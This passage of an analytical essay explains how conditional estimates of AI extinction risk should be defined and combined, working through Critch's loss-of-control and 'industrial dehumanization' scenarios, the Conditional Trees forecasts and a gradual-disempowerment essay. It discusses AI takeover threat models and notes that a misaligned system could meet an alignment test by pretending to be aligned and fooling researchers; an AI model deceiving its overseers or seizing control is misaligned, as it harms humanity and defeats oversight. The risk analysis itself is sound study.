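Combining the remaining risk from one definition with the chance of success from the other gives the wrong overall risk. For example, forecasters might give a 33% chance that researchers will *find* a method before the deadline, and someone might combine this with a 10% risk that assumes developers *use* it. They would calculate an overall risk of 46% instead of 49%. With a five-year adoption lag, the correct figure rises to 57%, but the mistaken calculation still gives 46% because it doesn't include the lag.

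### Critch's estimate

Andrew Critch expects most of the danger to come after people have escaped an early loss of control. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he estimates an 85% chance that humanity will not survive the development of AI. He divides this estimate into two parts.

| Cause of extinction | Probability | When most of the risk falls |
|---|---|---|
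| People lose control of one of the first few AGI systems | 35% | 28 points before 2030, with everyone dead before 2040 |
| People gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI after its development | An additional 50% | 40 points between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050 |

He calls the gradual process "industrial dehumanization", and it doesn't require any AI system to seize power. Companies automate one industry after another until mining, construction, manufacturing, freight and the other industries that machines need can run without people. Meanwhile, the industries that serve only people, such as health care, agriculture and education, decline. People then die out through pollution, exhausted resources, armed conflict or a combination of these.

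Critch expects between 1% and 10% of people to go along with it. Some would put their own goals ahead of humanity's survival, and others would see machines as humanity's rightful successors. He bases this partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, which led him to conclude that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, are comfortable with causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. This impression comes from his own acquaintances rather than a survey.

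The 50% is a share of all futures, so it isn't the remaining risk after an escape from early loss of control. In a reply to a reader, Critch confirmed that the two causes don't overlap. If people lose control and the machines then kill them by taking over industry, he counts that in the 35%. Of 100 futures, 35 therefore end in early loss of control, 50 end in industrial dehumanization and 15 have survivors. Leaving out the 35 gives

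50 / (100 − 35) = 50 / 65 ≈ 77%

This conditional figure is closest to the "solved in time" reading, with the arrival of the first few AGI systems as the deadline. But like the figures calculated from Christiano's estimate, it is conditional on people escaping, whether or not they solve alignment. Critch thinks the best protection against early loss of control is regulation that bans fully automated AI research, which could work without any progress on alignment.

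The limitation matters less for Critch's estimate because humanity survives in so few of his futures. Whichever of the 65 futures are the ones where alignment is solved in time, at most 15 of them can end well. If developers solve alignment in time in 30 of the 100 futures, at least 15 of those 30 still end in extinction, so the remaining risk is at least 50%. If they solve it in time in 50, the remaining risk is at least 70%. His numbers give a low remaining risk only if alignment is rarely solved in time and nearly all the futures where humanity survives are ones where it is.

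Critch's reasoning also suggests that he would give a high figure. He says that technical work on making AI obey helps with loss of control but doesn't address industrial dehumanization, since the AI may be obeying people who don't care whether humanity survives. One reader of his post doubted that the process would be so slow, arguing that if AI could replace the whole human economy, someone would probably use it to kill everyone much faster, deliberately or by accident. Extinction would then have a different cause, but it would still count toward the remaining risk because the AI would be doing what somebody told it to do.

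A better objection is that people who have obedient AI could ask it how to avoid dying out. Critch is right only if they fail to ask, ignore the answer or can't act on it. He thinks avoiding extinction requires lasting worldwide coordination to protect the industries that serve people. That may be a lot to expect, but capable and honest advisers might help with it, so 77% looks high for a future in which alignment is solved. Someone who accepted his account of the danger but gave people even odds of averting it would estimate the risk at about 38%.

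### Other estimates that assume solved alignment

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) come closest to a direct forecast in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (people with exceptional records of predicting events) to find out which future developments would most change their views on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They defined extinction as the world population falling below 5,000 with AI as a direct cause.

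One of the resulting questions was whether an aligned AGI will exist by 2070. A system has to meet four conditions:

- It scores at least 90% on average in an exam covering 57 subjects, and at least 75% in each.
- It solves at least 90% of a set of programming problems of the kind used in job interviews.
- It does well on the best available alignment tests, according to a panel of experts.
- In a survey of leading AI safety researchers, the median respondent is at least 75% confident that it is truly aligned and not pretending, and fewer than 10% think it is more likely than not to be pretending.

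The six experts who answered gave a 46% chance that no such system will exist. On average, they thought its absence would multiply the risk of extinction by 1.5. The average risk among all the experts was 17%, so without an aligned AGI it would be about 25.5%. The risk with one then has to be whatever makes the average come out at 17%:

(17% − 0.46 × 25.5%) / 0.54 ≈ 10%

This is only approximate because it combines averages from slightly different groups. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that their samples are small and that all the experts were already highly concerned about AI.

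This 10% means something different from the 10% in the worked example. A single aligned system is enough to meet the condition, even if nobody else uses the method. That system can also appear long after a more dangerous one, as long as it exists by 2070. The forecast therefore fits "solved eventually", with an end date added. Its 10% can include extinction caused by another company's misaligned system. If AI killed everyone in 2040 before anyone had built an aligned AGI, that future would count among those without an aligned AGI. The condition also depends on what researchers believe, so a misaligned system could meet it by fooling them all.

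The eight superforecasters reacted in the opposite way. They gave a 34% chance that no aligned AGI will exist by 2070, but thought that its absence would lower the risk of extinction to about 0.8 times their average of 0.25%. The same calculation puts the risk with an aligned AGI at about 0.28%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have taken the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there is no AGI at all, and so none to cause extinction. If so, a condition that seems to be about safety has again selected for something else, in this case whether AGI exists.

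The experts' figures probably include some of the same effect. If 16 of their 46 percentage points represented futures with no AGI and no risk, the risk in the other 30, where AGI exists but none of it is aligned, would be about 39% instead of 25.5%. To measure how much protection alignment gives, an estimator should compare only futures in which somebody builds dangerous AI.

A more direct statement, though without a number, appears in *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*. The essay predicts that even if people solve the alignment of AI to its user and developer, and nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, they will voluntarily hand over more and more power until AI systems control the future. It adds, "It is unlikely that humans survive it for long." Because the prediction assumes that nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, it is about alignment solved in time. "Unlikely" suggests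 a remaining risk above 50%, but "for long" could mean ten years or a thousand, so the claim isn't properly comparable with a forecast for 2100.

| Source | Condition | Remaining risk | Nearest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dickens | Alignment is easy, and methods for weaker AI work on superintelligence | 10%, for extinction through misalignment only | A method exists and people know it, but may not use it |
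| Critch | People escape extinction through early loss of control | 77%, calculated from his figures | Solved in time, though other ways of escaping also count |
| McCaslin and colleagues, experts | Researchers believe that at least one AGI is aligned by 2070 | About 10%, calculated | Solved eventually, with an end date |
| McCaslin and colleagues, superforecasters | The same | About 0.28%, calculated | The same |
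| *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* | AI is aligned to its user and developer, and nothing more dramatic goes wrong first | Long survival is "unlikely" | Solved in time |

These sources disagree about AI, but they also estimate different risks, so both could be right. Dickens counts only the danger from misalignment, while Critch's 77% consists entirely of a danger that Dickens leaves out.

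### A model sentence

A statement like "if alignment is solved, p(doom) is 10%" leaves the reader to guess almost everything. Even "doom" is unclear. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that some people use it for literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. A complete version for the worked example would be:

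The probability that AI causes human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential by 2100 is 10% if two conditions hold. Every developer able to build AI that could take over the world must be using a working alignment method by the time such AI first becomes possible, and such methods must remain in use and keep working until 2100.

The deadline is the time when AI first becomes able to take over. A reader could instead use the arrival of weak AGI. With that earlier deadline, the 10% may hardly change, but developers would have less time and so would be less likely to meet the condition.

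The adoption condition is that every developer able to build such AI is using the method. Without it, the figure in the example rises to 20%.

The time window applies to both the alignment methods and the catastrophe. Suppose the condition covered only the first dangerous systems, and developers had a 77% chance of keeping all the later ones aligned, as in the earlier calculation with five generations. If a later failure is as dangerous as a missed deadline, the remaining risk is 0.77 × 0.10 + 0.23 × 0.64, or about 22%. The sentence should also make clear whether the catastrophe must be complete by the end date or only unavoidable. The difference is large for Critch, because he expects that many people will still be alive in 2040 but that their extinction will already be certain.

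Risk estimates need a clearly stated outcome because definitions of existential catastrophe also vary. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which also published *Conditional Trees*, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. It defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, in which the population stays below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. A permanent dictatorship over billions of people would not count. By the end of the project, the median sceptic gave a 0.12% chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100, but a 30% chance of a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including very low human well-being.

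The statement is much more useful if it also gives the chance that the condition is met and the risk if it isn't. In the example these are 27% and 64%, which combine with the 10% to give the overall 49%. The Forecasting Research Institute gives a similar illustration, in which someone sees a 20% chance of some event, a 6.2% risk of catastrophe if it happens and 29.7% if it doesn't. Together these give 25%, the person's overall estimate. If a forecaster's numbers don't combine to match the overall estimate, at least one of them is wrong, or the forecaster has changed the meaning of "solved" partway through.
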